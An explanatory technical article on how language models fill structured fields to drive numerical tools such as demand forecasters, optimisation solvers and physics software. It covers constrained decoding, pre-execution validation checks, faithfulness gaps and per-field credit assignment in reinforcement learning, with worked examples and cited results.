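# Structured actions between language models and numerical tools: checking, steering and credit assignment

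## What is a structured action, and how does it reach a numerical tool?

A structured action is a set of fields that a language model fills in to direct a numerical tool. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A numerical tool is a separate program that computes numbers from given inputs, such as a forecaster, a solver or a calculator. Each field has a name and a fixed meaning, and a schema specifies which fields an action has and which values each may take. The usual alternative is a free-form rationale, which is reasoning written as ordinary text with no fixed parts.

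Developers split the work this way because the two programs can use different information. *ReasonCast* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a demand-forecasting system at Alibaba, notes that a forecaster cannot infer a future holiday or promotion that its inputs leave out. A language model can read about the holiday in a calendar or an email, but the case for having it also produce the numbers is weak. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate number series more accurately than specialised forecasters. It cites one experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

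Structured actions also let software check individual fields before the tool runs, analysts change them, and training procedures score them. How much of this works in practice depends on the path the fields take from the model to the tool and back.

### One call from request to answer

Take an invented case. A travel company's forecaster, which sees only past sales, predicts 100 tickets a day over a three-day holiday. An analyst asks a language model to revise that forecast. The model's input contains the request, the forecast, last year's sales and the schema of a tool that adjusts forecasts. The model emits this:

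```
{
  "tool": "adjust_forecast",
  "event": "spring holiday",
  "start": "2027-05-01",
  "end": "2027-05-03",
  "direction": "down",
  "size_percent": 60
}
```

The action is written in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. An ordinary software parser turns the string into separate values, so that `direction` holds the word "down" and `size_percent` holds the number 60. Validation rules can then reject the action before any forecast changes. If it passes, the tool finds the three dates, computes 100 × (1 − 0.60) = 40 for each, and returns 40. The software adds that number to the model's input, and the model writes a reply telling the analyst to expect about 40 tickets a day over the holiday, down from 100.

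Xu and colleagues describe this loop in three steps. The model samples an action from a distribution that depends on the current state, a program executes the action and returns an observation, and an update rule combines the state, action and observation into the next state. A system may repeat the loop many times, retrieving documents or calling other tools, before it issues a forecast, though the ticket example runs it only once.

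A free-form rationale for the same change might read: "The route was very quiet over last year's holiday, because most of its passengers travel for work. Sales will probably drop by more than half, so plan for around 40 a day." A person would take this as the same decision, but a program would have trouble with it because "more than half" covers a fall of 55% as well as one of 80%, the text gives no dates, and no calculation connects the drop to the 40. If the analyst changed "more than half" to "about a quarter", the 40 would not change until the model rewrote the passage.

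A field's fixed meaning matters as much as its fixed place. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Trip.com that revises forecasts of daily ticket sales. One of its records for the New Year holiday has the mode "multiply" and the value 0.60. The value is the share that remains, so a forecast of 100 tickets would become 60. In the invented example, by contrast, a size of 60 with the direction "down" leaves 40. Either convention works if the model, the tool and the reader all use the same one.

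The Trip.com records also have fields for a reason, the supporting evidence and a confidence level, which hold free text or a rating. The arithmetic uses only the mode, the dates and the value, so a structured action can include a free-form rationale that has no effect on the number.

### Origins

The approach took shape in 2022 and 2023, in research on solving word problems with language models. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), the model writes a short Python program and an interpreter computes the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the Codex model solved 72.0% this way, against 65.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in words and states the answer itself. When the researchers put much larger numbers into the questions, the gap grew to 61.2% against 23.1%. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues,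 2023) extended this division of work between model and solver to planning, family relationships and general knowledge, with a different symbolic language and solver for each. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to place calls inside running text. Each call consisted of a tool's name and an input. Generation paused at the call, software inserted the result, and generation resumed. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) announced a commercial feature that makes outputs match a schema supplied by the developer. The company's earlier JSON mode had aimed at valid JSON without guaranteeing particular fields.

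### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a schema by blocking, during generation, every token that would break the required format. Describing the schema in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure. Before each new token, a checking program takes the text so far and tries every token in the vocabulary as a continuation. It returns a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens the format allows. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, so the model's next token must be one the format allows.

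*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a simple JSON grammar in which only two tokens can follow an opening brace: a quotation mark, which starts a field name, or a closing brace, which ends an empty object. The ticket schema requires a tool name, so it also rules out the closing brace.

Suppose generation has reached the value of `direction`, and the model gives "down" a probability of 0.60, "lower" 0.25, "up" 0.05 and everything else 0.10. The schema allows only "up" and "down", so the software masks the other options and rescales these two probabilities to sum to one, which gives "down" about 0.92 and "up" about 0.08. Because the mask doesn't take meaning into account, both probabilities grow by the same factor, and the probability of "lower" is not transferred to its synonym "down".

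Commercial interfaces now offer constrained sampling as a setting. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documents an option that restricts sampling so that tool inputs match a JSON Schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, such enforcement prevents malformed JSON, missing required fields and values of the wrong type. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one engine, XGrammar, computes many of its masks in advance and adds almost no delay in some settings.

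*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the guarantee as a property of the decoding procedure, under which any completed string belongs to the grammar, but the string may never be completed and its content may be wrong. A model can reach its length limit halfway through the ticket action and leave an unfinished object, or it can complete the action with "up" in place of "down" and still satisfy the schema. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* says that such constraints control form but not content, and that a strict mask might also block deliberation the model needs.

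Some systems don't use the mask and instead repair mistakes afterwards. In *TS-Reasoner*, by Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), a language model sees definitions and worked examples in its prompt, then plans an analysis as a sequence of named operators, such as ForecastOP. A program executes the plan. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and writes a new plan, up to a set number of attempts.

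### The probability of an action

Whether or not a mask is in force, the model writes the action from left to right. The Klear Team at Kuaishou, in *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a report on training models to use tools, expressed the probability of a tool call as a product:

$$P(\text{action} \mid h) = P(f \mid h) \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{arg}_j \mid h, f, \text{arg}_1, \ldots, \text{arg}_{j-1})$$

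Here *h* is everything already in the model's context, including any reasoning it has written, *f* is the chosen tool, and the arguments are the values of the *m* fields. In the ticket example, the formula multiplies the probability of choosing the adjustment tool by the probability of the event given that tool, then by the probability of the start date given the tool and the event, and so on down to the size.

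Each factor in the product depends on all the choices before it, so the fields are not independent. For example, the model might give a size of 60 a probability of 0.4 after writing "down" but only 0.02 after writing "up", since few holidays raise sales on this route by 60%. An analyst who changes the direction but keeps the size may therefore create a combination that the model would almost never produce. The order of the fields can also matter, because a model that has to state the size before the direction chooses the size without a written direction and may produce a different mixture of actions.

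Ordinary text can be factorised in the same way as structured actions. *Klear-AgentForge* writes the probability of a passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The free-form rationale about the quiet route can be factorised this way too. The formula for fields follows from the formula for tokens, because the probability of a field value is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that make it up.

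The schema fixes where each decision will appear and what it will mean before the model writes anything. In a rationale, the decision that sales will fall might appear in the word "quiet", the word "drop" or the final figure, and its place might change from one sample to the next. In fifty sampled ticket actions, the direction is always in the `direction` field, so a program can count how many have the value "down" and compare those actions with the rest.

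*Decode-Time Grammars* measures how much choice the mask leaves by adding up, over all the tokens in an output, the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens allowed at that point. Braces and field names contribute zero bits because the format allows only one option. A choice between "up" and "down" contributes one bit, if each is a single token. In unconstrained text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every token contributes about 16.6 bits. The measure ignores the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed tokens, so the choice between "up" and "down" contributes one bit even when the model is 99% certain of "down".

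### Three links where faithfulness can fail

Lyu and colleagues distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately represents how the model reached its answer, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. Their example of the gap is a problem in which John sells some of his 13 Lego sets at $15 each, buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. The model's written reasoning produces the sums $195, $160 and $200, and then announces that he has 0 sets left. No step leads to 0. (The correct answer is 2.)

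When the chain includes a numerical tool, a step may fail to depend on the step before it, or to report it accurately, in three places.

A model's action may not follow from its stated reasoning. The model may reason that sales will fall by 60% and then write 40 in the size field, or it may write 60 for a reason it never mentions. Executing the action fixes neither problem. The later version of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) acknowledges that its guarantee covers only the solving stage, and that the stage in which the model translates a question into symbols remains opaque. In one of the paper's experiments, removing the explanatory comments from the example programs in the prompt made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets, but greatly reduced it on the fourth, which concerned family relationships. The comments may help a reader more than they guide the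 code, but accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell.

When a deterministic program executes the fields of a structured action, the result necessarily depends on those fields. *Logic-LM* (2023) bases its guarantee on this dependence. A language model translates a logic problem into symbols, and a solver derives the answer. The guarantee holds only if the translation is correct, because the solver will process a wrong translation just as reliably. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) reports a system for answering questions about documents. The model lists the requested quantity, the quoted facts, the units and an arithmetic expression, and local code evaluates the expression to 40 digits. The same expression always gives the same value, but the model can still pick the wrong quantity, for example by counting a promised payment as one already made.

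The model can also misstate the tool's result when it writes the report. If the tool returns 40, the model may wrongly tell the analyst that sales will fall by 40%. A similar error is possible in *Toolformer*'s calculator example, where the tool divides 400 by 1,400 and returns 0.29, which the model then writes as "29%". *Logic-LM* allows either a language model or a set of fixed rules to do this step. Fixed rules that copy the number into a template would remove the risk but make the answer stiffer.

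Even when each step in a chain follows from the one before, the result can be wrong, and a correct answer can come from a chain with a broken step or a false claim. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the system correctly answered "True" when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but the answer followed from reasoning that included the false claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. Xu and colleagues point out that such cases are harder to notice in forecasting, because nobody knows the true outcome when the forecast is made.

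Handing over the calculation helps only if the model can set it up correctly. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and Lange (2026) gave models the formulas and correct input values for medical risk scores and similar calculations. The models wrote Python, which a restricted program then ran. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 90.5% accuracy this way, against 83.5% when it did the arithmetic itself. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 75.3% with Python and 72.0% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

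### Exact and learned coupling

How reliably an action determines the result depends on how the tool uses the action's fields. Some tools apply them as exact operations. The Trip.com system, for example, can multiply, add to or clip the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the values on particular days. Anyone with the action and the original forecast can calculate the result by hand, and a 60% reduction to a forecast of 100 tickets always gives 40.

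Other tools take in the fields through learned weights, the numbers a neural network adjusts during training. In *ReasonCast*, a language model fills in seven fields: the event's relevance, the main event, the direction of demand, the shape of the change over time, an amplitude multiplier, a peak multiplier and a short narrative. A text encoder and a small network convert these fields into vectors, which enter Chronos-2 through a learned attention mechanism. Chronos-2 is a time-series foundation model, a forecasting model pretrained on many number series and usable on new ones without retraining. A learned gate sets how strongly the vectors affect each forecast. A second path scales the forecast up or down by a factor that also depends on the gate.

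This design does not guarantee that an amplitude of 0.4 will multiply the forecast by 0.4. Given the ticket action, such a system might return 52 or 71, and only testing can show whether "down" reliably lowers the number. The result is exact only when the model skips the intervention, because a mask then switches off both paths and leaves the original forecast unchanged.

The learned coupling in *ReasonCast* can discount a harmful field because its gate takes account of how volatile recent demand has been and how uncertain the original forecast is. An exact tool lacks this protection, so if the model writes 60 where 30 was right, the forecast falls by 60%. The advantage of an exact tool is that the error is easy to see in the action.

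The distinction is about how a field enters the tool, so a tool with a neural network inside can still apply its fields exactly. *TS-Reasoner* can call Chronos or another pretrained forecaster, with fields that specify the model and the number of future steps. If the request is for 18 steps, the operator produces 18, even though learned weights determine the values.

### An example from particle physics

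The design also appears outside forecasting. *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building* (Saad, 2026) presents a program for physicists who want to extend the Standard Model, the established theory of the known particles and forces. A user describes a new particle in ordinary language, and the language model translates the description into a short set of fields: the particle's name, whether it is a scalar or a fermion, whether it is real, and its SU(3) representation, SU(2) representation and hypercharge, which determine how it takes part in the known interactions.

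Conventional symbolic software then does all the algebra. It enumerates the possible combinations of particles, keeps those that the theory's symmetries permit, and assembles them into a Lagrangian, the expression that defines the theory. It also tests for anomalies, which would make the theory inconsistent, and derives the matrices that give the particles' masses. The language model works out what the user wants, fills in the fields, chooses which tool to call and summarises the results. For requests that match a known command, the program can skip the language model.

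The coupling here is exact, so the main risk is in translating the user's words into the fields. Leaving out whether a particle is a scalar or a fermion, or getting the sign of its hypercharge wrong, can produce a materially different theory, and the software would derive that theory's consequences just as accurately. When a description is incomplete, the program therefore shows the user its proposed interpretation and waits for confirmation before building anything. The symbolic software directly generates a document containing the full formulas for the user, and the language model writes only the short reply in the chat.

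## Which errors can be caught before the tool runs?

The physics program prompts its user to confirm each interpretation because no rule in the software can determine whether a hypercharge is the one the user meant. Rules can catch many other mistakes in a structured action before a wrong number reaches anyone. Which mistakes they catch depends on whether the software can compare the action with a grammar, a schema, the other fields, stored data or a second run of the tool.

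### Five checks on the ticket action

The weakest check is whether the action parses. If the model reaches its length limit before writing the closing brace, the parser fails and the forecast stays at 100 tickets. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model list the quantities in word problems as JSON. The output failed to parse for 50 of the 289 problems in one collection and 83 of the 211 in a harder one. Constrained decoding prevents most of these failures, but it doesn't make the content right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema raised the share of well-formed tool calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models in the same test already produced well-formed calls every time, and enforcing the schema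 didn't change their accuracy.

A type and range check compares each value with the schema. *Gecko* (2026), which describes a simulated environment for testing tool calls, lists the usual rules: required fields must be present, unknown fields must be absent, and values must have the right type and fall within any numeric bounds or list of options. For the ticket action, these rules reject "sixty" as a size and "lower" as a direction. They can also reject a start date of 1 June if the forecast ends on 31 May, but only if the software takes that limit from the current forecast, because a fixed schema can only require that the value be a date.

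Range checks catch some unit errors and miss others. In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a model that read "90% confidence" as 90 where the solver needed the probability 0.9. A field limited to values between 0 and 1 would reject 90. A range check would miss the opposite error in the ticket action, writing 0.6 for 60%, because 0.6 is also a valid percentage. That error lowers the forecast only from 100 to 99.4.

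Fields that are each valid alone can still contradict one another. A consistency check rejects an end date that comes before the start date, or a fall of 160%, which would leave minus 60 tickets. It can also compare a new action with earlier ones and reject a second 60% cut for the same holiday, which would take the forecast from 40 to 16. *ReasonCast* also has such filters. Consistency checks don't catch fields that are wrong but agree with each other.

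To check evidence, the schema needs a field that cites it. If the ticket action must cite last year's sales for the same holiday, software can look up the figures and reject the action when they don't exist or don't match the record. Li and Hai apply a similar rule to solver problems by requiring every value in the model's list of quantities to appear in the problem text. The formulation refers to those quantities by identifier, and software rejects it before solving if it uses an unknown identifier or omits a declared quantity. When the evidence is a conversation, a lookup may not be enough. The validator in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) therefore applies fixed rules to the format and uses language models to judge whether the conversation supports a value or the calling model invented it.

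An action can cite real evidence that doesn't support it. For example, it might raise the forecast by 60% and correctly cite last year's holiday sales of 40 tickets a day, even though that figure points to a decrease. A stricter rule could calculate the change from the cited figures and reject any action in the opposite direction. That would catch this error, but it would also block a justified increase in a year when the destination hosts a football final.

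The last check is replay, in which software applies the logged action to the original forecast again and compares the two results. A mismatch means that the tool has hidden randomness, a log entry is missing or someone made a change by hand. Replay requires a trial run, so it does not prevent the calculation, but it does protect the people who use the forecast.

The ticket action passes all five checks even with "up" in place of "down". It parses, its values are legal and consistent, its evidence exists, and every replay gives 160 tickets a day, for a holiday that sold 40 a day last year. An action the model should not have issued at all can also pass, such as when the analyst only asked how last year's holiday went. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured how reliably models declined to call a tool when they should, and the results ranged from 46.0% to 91.5%.

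### The Trip.com forecast-revision system

The system that Liao and colleagues built at Trip.com uses several of these checks. It keeps a table with columns for the date, actual sales, the baseline forecast and the final forecast. TimesFM, a time-series foundation model, supplies the baseline. A language-model agent, which chooses and carries out steps in a loop, may revise only the final forecast, so a planner can always see what the agent changed and go back to the baseline.

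The agent has four permitted edits. It can copy the baseline into the final column, transform a range of dates, replace the values on selected dates, or apply a list of edits prepared separately for several events. The paper describes the state of the work at step *t* as

$$W_t = (X, F_{\text{base}}, F_t, E_t, A_t)$$

where *X* is past sales, $F_{\text{base}}$ the baseline, $F_t$ the current version of the final forecast, $E_t$ the evidence gathered so far and $A_t$ the log of earlier actions. The agent's next action must belong to the valid set for $W_t$, which can contain tool actions, revision actions and the choice to stop.

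Tool actions look up holidays, past sales or notes from earlier forecasts and add what they find to the evidence. Revision actions change the final forecast. Valid actions cannot change past sales, the baseline or anything outside the forecast period, and the rules may also exclude duplicate or conflicting edits. Validity depends on the current state, so an edit that was valid once may be invalid the second time. The log records each accepted action. Because the baseline never changes, software can replay the log from the start if the log keeps the exact values.

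Other rules exist only as instructions in the agent's prompt. The agent must give evidence and a confidence rating for every revision, leave the forecast alone if the baseline already reflects the event, and review its own log for empty evidence and implausible effects. A language model can fail to follow an instruction, so these rules are weaker than the validator's limits on dates and columns.

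A program could check many of the details in the published log entries. The New Year entry supports its multiplier of 0.60 with sales of 807.6 on 1 January 2025 and 1,336.5 on the following working day (rescaled to hide the true volumes). Software could look up both numbers and confirm that their ratio is 0.604. The Spring Festival entries are inconsistent. Both cite the holiday calendar, but one labels 15 to 23 February 2026 as working days before Chinese New Year and the other labels the same dates as the festival itself. The dates are real, so a program would find the mistake only by checking the labels against the calendar. The mistake may have been introduced when Liao and colleagues condensed the entries for publication.

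In the Spring Festival case, the system forecast 23 days of ticket sales on one domestic air route, starting on 1 February 2026. The measure of error was mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales. Over the nine-day holiday, the revised forecast had an error of 32.84%, compared with 262.76% for TimesFM alone and 155.95% for Prophet, a statistical forecasting program that had holiday information. TimesFM had forecast ordinary demand for a period when sales collapsed.

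A second case covered 126 days and four holidays:

| Period | Prophet | TimesFM | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 38.7% | 51.5% | 4.65% |
| Spring Festival | 167.5% | 241.9% | 29.79% |
| Qingming | 31.4% | 52.8% | 28.68% |
| Labor Day | 37.6% | 103.2% | 12.15% |
| All 126 days | 27.3% | 38.1% | 18.91% |

The average error over the full period, measured in tickets instead of percentages, was slightly larger than Prophet's, at 185.72 against 182.92. The advantage over Prophet was smallest at Qingming, a three-day holiday for which the log contains an edit to only the last day. That edit was legal, and validating it could not reveal that the other two days might need edits too.

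These cases show that a language model can turn holiday evidence into legal edits that greatly reduce the error on this route, but not that the fields caused the improvement. The main Spring Festival edit based its values on the previous year's sales for the matching days of the lunar calendar. A short script could do much the same without a language model, but Liao and colleagues did not test one. They also didn't ask the same model to revise the forecast in free text, which might have been just as accurate. And a few holidays on one route are not enough to estimate how often the agent makes a legal but harmful edit.

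The system can discover such an edit later, when actual sales arrive and it compares them with both forecasts. It then stores a lesson for future sessions. In a trial over three ordinary weeks, access to these lessons raised the forecast error from 12.35% to 13.15% in the second week and lowered it from 7.96% to 5.23% in the third. The same comparison would reveal an "up 60%" error, but only after the holiday.

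### Valid but wrong solver formulations

Research on optimisation solvers better shows how often a valid tool request is wrong, because researchers can work out the right answers in advance. A solver finds the best plan under stated limits, such as the cheapest ordering schedule that keeps stock within a warehouse's capacity. The language model writes the objective and constraints, and the solver cannot check whether they match what the user asked for.

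*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 190 retail inventory problems, made from 38 hand-written formulations with five numerical variants each. A typical problem covers three to five products over four to eight periods, with 10 to 30 interacting constraints on things like shelf life, storage and delivery times. Each model read the description and data and wrote a Python program for Gurobi, a commercial solver. The researchers counted how many programs returned a feasible solution and how many gave an answer that matched the reference. For most problems, a match meant an optimal value within 0.01% of the reference value.

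A successful run can be very weak evidence of a correct request. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a feasible solution for 91.1% of the problems but a correct answer for only one of the 190 (0.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 produced a feasible solution for 72.1% and a correct answer for 22.6%. The problems were hard by design. On MAMO-ComplexLP, a collection of shorter problems whose constraints interact less, DeepSeek's rates were 93.6% feasible and 60.1% correct, and Claude's were 94.1% and 70.4%. Newer models may do better than these two, which the researchers tested by February 2026. The rates don't carry over to small schemas, because a Python program leaves far more room for error than a ticket action with six fields.

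Gao and colleagues studied errors closer to filling in a field wrongly. GPT-5 failed 30 times on 248 resource-allocation problems. In five of those failures, the program crashed. In the other 25, it had the right number of variables and constraints but produced the wrong optimal value. In one, the model copied the coefficient 3.16 into a constraint where it didn't belong, which moved the optimum from 581.41 to 580.06. A type check would accept the number, and so would a check that it appears in the problem text, because the text gives it for a different constraint.

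Errors that produce no error message are also harder to repair. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model three rounds to reflect on its failed solver programs. The model corrected 66.7% of those that crashed or that the solver found infeasible, but only 21.4% of the larger group that ran but misstated the problem.

Measuring the result can catch errors that checking the request before the tool runs cannot. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested language models that operate computer-aided design software. In 22 of 156 single attempts, the model declared the task finished after producing a valid solid object that failed at least one check against what was requested. When the models had to measure the object before declaring success, this happened in 5 of 156 attempts.

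Li and Hai check formulations of solver problems with trial calculations that need no reference answer. For example, raising a budget limit can never make the best plan worse, so a formulation in which it does must be faulty. The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct formulations. They caught 44.5% of deliberately inserted errors when the software had a reference structure, and 29.2% when it had only the formulation and a list of quantities. Without the reference structure, they caught none of the missing constraints, because a deleted constraint leaves nothing to test.

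### Checking a free-form rationale

A free-form rationale allows fewer automatic checks because a program must first find the decisions in it. Another language model would usually have to convert the rationale about the quiet route into dates, a direction and a size before any rule could apply. An alarm might then come from a mistake in either the rationale or the conversion. Li and Hai encountered this problem when a model labelled the quantities in ordinary text as capacities, costs and so on. Their tests flagged 155 formulations that had the correct optimal value, but a case-by-case review traced only 23.2% of the flags to genuine defects. Wrong labels caused many of the others.

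One argument for free text is that a person or a second model can read it and notice errors that no schema anticipates. For example, an analyst who knows that a football final falls on this year's holiday would question a forecast based on last year's quiet one, even if the schema has no field for sporting events.

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of reading for solver problems. One language model summarises the structure of the request, another translates the finished formulation back into words, and a third compares the two. Further models explain the solver's answer in ordinary language and check it for absurdities. The method can catch a missing rule that the request never states, such as the rule that water flowing into an intermediate reservoir must also flow out.

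Li and Hai compared their formal tests with second-model review on 132 faulty formulations and 60 correct ones. The formal tests caught 47.7% of the faulty formulations and raised no false alarms. The best reviewer, a vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash, caught 93.2% but wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct ones. Li and Hai then excluded 24 errors that were harmless or that their tests could not detect. Of the remaining 108, the two methods together caught 106, only one of which the reviewer had missed. The advantage of the formal tests is that each alarm proves a conflict with the stated role of a particular quantity. Most of the reviewer's false alarms came from requiring whole-number answers where the reference formulation allowed fractions.

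Other reviewers raise many more false alarms. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used exact logical checks to identify 1,905 cases in which a model's written mathematics disagreed with its code and 7,867 in which the two were equivalent. Opt-Verifier's structural review flagged 86.9% of the mismatches, but also 58.2% of the equivalent pairs. The 58.2% overstates the false alarms, because the mathematics and code can agree with each other while both misstate the request. But only about 3,300 of the equivalent pairs lacked a correct final answer, and the review flagged 4,576, so at least roughly 1,300 of its alarms were for pairs with a correct answer.

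The reviewers in these studies examined mathematical formulations or descriptions generated from them. A reviewer can read a structured action in the same way, along with its rationale if it includes one, as the Trip.com entries do. None of the studies measured whether reviewers find more errors in free text than in fields.

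## How do separate fields help training reward the right decision?

Checks before the tool runs can't reject a legal action with the wrong direction, so the model has to get better at choosing directions. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces actions, a program scores the results with a number called a reward, and an update makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output raised or lowered the reward. Separate fields make this easier because a program can score each decision on its own, but a widely used training method adds the scores together and discards most of that detail.

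### One advantage for every token

The method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, set out the procedure. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and a formula compares each score with the group's average:

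$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response *i*, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $A_i$ is the response's advantage. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so training makes them all more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go.

Suppose the model writes four versions of the ticket action, and each earns one point for the right direction, one for the right size and one for the right timing:

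| Response | Direction | Size | Timing | Total | Overall advantage | Direction advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The totals have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives the overall advantages. The last column applies the same formula to the direction scores alone. Response 1 correctly wrote "down", but GRPO makes that choice less likely because the size and dates were wrong. Responses 3 and 4 incorrectly wrote "up", but GRPO doesn't make that choice less likely. If the text before the direction field is the same in all four responses, the updates to "down" from responses 1 and 2 cancel out, and the model learns nothing about direction even though half the responses got it wrong.

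Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorCredit*, call this problem cross-component credit misassignment, which they define as a case where the overall advantage and a component's own advantage have opposite signs. Response 1 meets the definition. Responses 3 and 4 don't, because their overall advantage is zero, but their error also goes uncorrected.

Much of the damage from a shared advantage is noise, which more samples can reduce. Over many groups, "down" will appear with both right and wrong sizes, and if the other scores are unrelated to the direction, their effects average out. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a shared advantage as crude but workable for shorter outputs.

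A schema allows a more precise update. The probability of an action is a product with one factor per field, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per field. Leaving out clipping, GRPO multiplies the whole sum by one number, whereas separate advantages give each term its own:

$$A_i \sum_j \nabla \log P(\text{arg}_j \mid \ldots) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_j A_{i,j} \nabla \log P(\text{arg}_j \mid \ldots)$$

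The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make a field value more likely. The schema shows which tokens belong to which field, so software can apply the second version directly to the field values. The schema doesn't show which sentences of the earlier reasoning led to each value.

### AnchorCredit

AnchorCredit, a method from Alibaba, estimates those links. In its main experiment, a model receives a product's picture and description, reasons in ordinary text, and then fills in five fields: the packaged weight, length, width and height, and whether the product can be folded. Programs score the weight, the three dimensions together, and the foldability. The fields are the predictions, and no tool runs afterwards, so they are easier to score than an action that can be judged only by a tool's result.

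The model writes eight responses for each product. Software compares the eight responses' scores on each of the three components to compute an advantage for each component, and it also computes the usual overall advantage. It then puts the four sets of advantages on a common scale across the training batch. Their scales would otherwise differ, because all eight responses often agree about foldability, which makes their foldability advantages zero.

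The links come from attention, which determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. Software measures the attention from the tokens of the weight value to each reasoning sentence, averaged over the layers and attention heads it can access. It does the same for the other two components, then converts each sentence's three results into shares that sum to 100%.

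A gate then checks whether the shares differ enough to use. It sorts them and finds the largest gap between neighbours, which must be at least 16.7 percentage points when there are three components. If the gap is large enough, the gate selects the components above it whose share exceeds one third. Otherwise, the sentence keeps the overall advantage.

When the gate selects one component, the sentence receives that component's advantage. When it selects two, the sentence receives the average of their advantages, unless one is positive and the other negative. In that case, averaging could cancel them out, so the sentence receives the advantage of the component with the larger share. Tokens in the field values always receive their own component's advantage, and all remaining tokens receive the overall advantage. A last step rescales the advantages and limits them to between −3 and 3.

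In one recorded response, the model predicted that the package for a pair of earbuds would weigh 50 grams, measure 65 × 65 × 35 mm and not be foldable. The real package weighed 40 grams, measured 125 × 116 × 24 mm and couldn't be folded either. The sentence that estimates 50 grams had shares of 85.3% for weight, 10.4% for dimensions and 4.3% for foldability, so it received the weight advantage. The opening description of the product had shares of 29.9%, 39.2% and 30.9%, which were too even to pass the gate. GRPO would have given every sentence an advantage of +1.623, including those that put the length at about half its true value. AnchorCredit gave the sentences about dimensions −0.301, those about weight +1.681 and those about foldability +0.720.

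Li and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on 800 other products. They measured the total error as a percentage of the total true value. For weight, the error was 30.86% with GRPO and 25.12% with AnchorCredit. For dimensions, it was 22.48% with GRPO and 19.68% with AnchorCredit. The difference in foldability could be due to chance.

These figures come from one training run per method. Averaged over three runs with different random seeds, the weight error was 28.35% with GRPO and 26.10% with AnchorCredit, a smaller gap. If those averages include the first run, as the set-up suggests, the other two runs averaged about 27.1% with GRPO and 26.6% with AnchorCredit. Much of the single-run gain may therefore be due to an unusually poor GRPO run.

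Results on other tasks were mixed. In tracking what a customer has asked for in a dialogue, the share of turns with every field right rose from 75.31% to 81.31%. In extracting the participants in news events, the method made no clear difference. The gate's contribution is also uncertain. A variant with no gate and no rule for conflicting signs, which averaged all three advantages by their attention shares, had a weight error of 26.91%, against 25.76% for the full method in a matched run. That difference could be due to chance. Tracing the attention took 15% of the training time.

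### Credit to the fields alone

Li and colleagues also tested where the separate credit has to go:

| Separate credit given to | Weight error | Dimension error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 30.86% | 22.48% |
| Field values only | 30.80% | 21.88% |
| Reasoning only | 25.27% | 19.90% |
| Both | 25.12% | 19.68% |

Almost all of the gain came from giving credit to the reasoning, and giving credit to the field values barely changed the weight error. This is probably because the reasoning has already fixed the value before the model reaches the field. In the earbuds response, the reasoning already contains "roughly 50 grams", so the 50 in the weight field is nearly a copy. Training has little effect on a token that is nearly certain, because the gradient on the token's score inside the model is proportional to one minus its probability. That factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of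 50% but only 0.01 at 99%.

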